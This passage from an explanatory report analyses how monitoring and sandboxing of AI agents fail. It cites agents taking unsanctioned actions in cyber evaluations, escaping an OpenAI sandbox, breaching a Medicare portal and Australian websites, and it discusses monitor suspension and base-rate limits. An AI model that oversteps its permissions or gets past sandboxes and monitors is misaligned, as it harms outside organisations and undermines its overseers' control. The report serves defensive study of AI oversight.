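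A check before the exercise began would have helped. Toyoda and colleagues confirmed that each control blocked a test action before they relied on it. An evaluator could similarly try to reach an outside address from the test environment and start the exercise only if the attempt failed. Repeating the attempt during the run would catch a connection that someone opened later. Software can also cancel the run automatically if an attempt succeeds, based on the state of the network rather than the agent's behaviour.

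Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that after the Hugging Face attack the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for similar cases and had found no breaches of Australian government websites. Like OpenAI's review, the search was retrospective, so it could find breaches that earlier monitoring had missed but could not prevent them.

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The other accounts don't give a count out of a known total. With only 122 runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

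The 8% also can't be applied to ordinary office work, because it comes from cyber evaluations, in which a model is supposed to attack computer systems. Unsanctioned attacks are far more likely there than from an agent that answers customers' emails.

The count gives a rough idea of how much suspension could prevent. The 19 actions occurred in 10 runs, so a monitor that ended each run immediately after its first unsanctioned action would have prevented 9 of them. To prevent more, the monitor would have had to block actions before they ran or recognise warning signs earlier in the run.

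### What the case reports leave uncounted

These accounts show which part of a monitoring system failed. At Replit, nobody had turned a written rule into a permission. OpenAI's sandbox didn't enforce the limit it was built to enforce. In the Medicare case, the records existed, but no one compared them with a policy for weeks, and the warning was then passed on slowly. Irregular's network was connected when it should have been isolated, so better flagging would have done little there. A better sandbox might not have helped much with the Medicare portal if the agent needed the web for its task.

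The reports can't show how often such failures happen, because failures go unreported when an organisation neither looks for them nor discloses them. Lemkin's case became known because he posted about it to a large audience, and the Medicare breach because OpenAI looked for problems and then sent an email.

Cases in which a control worked are even less visible. When OpenAI's earlier models reached the edge of the sandbox, they stopped and returned to the user. The sandbox may have prevented a deviation each time, but nobody has published a count of these cases, so its failure rate can't be calculated.

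OpenAI's review doesn't give a reliable rate of incidents. It covered "billions" of evaluation and training runs, and by October the company had told more than 100 organisations about incidents, which works out to roughly one organisation for every ten million runs, or fewer. But OpenAI was still working through about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 dedicated processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The total is also a count of organisations rather than deviations, and it leaves out anything that stayed inside OpenAI's own systems or that the reviewing models didn't recognise. Many of the runs may have had no internet access.

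Even if the true rate were ten times higher, at one incident per million runs, Axelsson's base-rate problem would still apply. A monitor that wrongly suspended only one run in 10,000 would stop about 100 harmless runs for each real incident. A laboratory could restart those runs without much trouble, but a company whose agents pay refunds would keep about 100 customers waiting.
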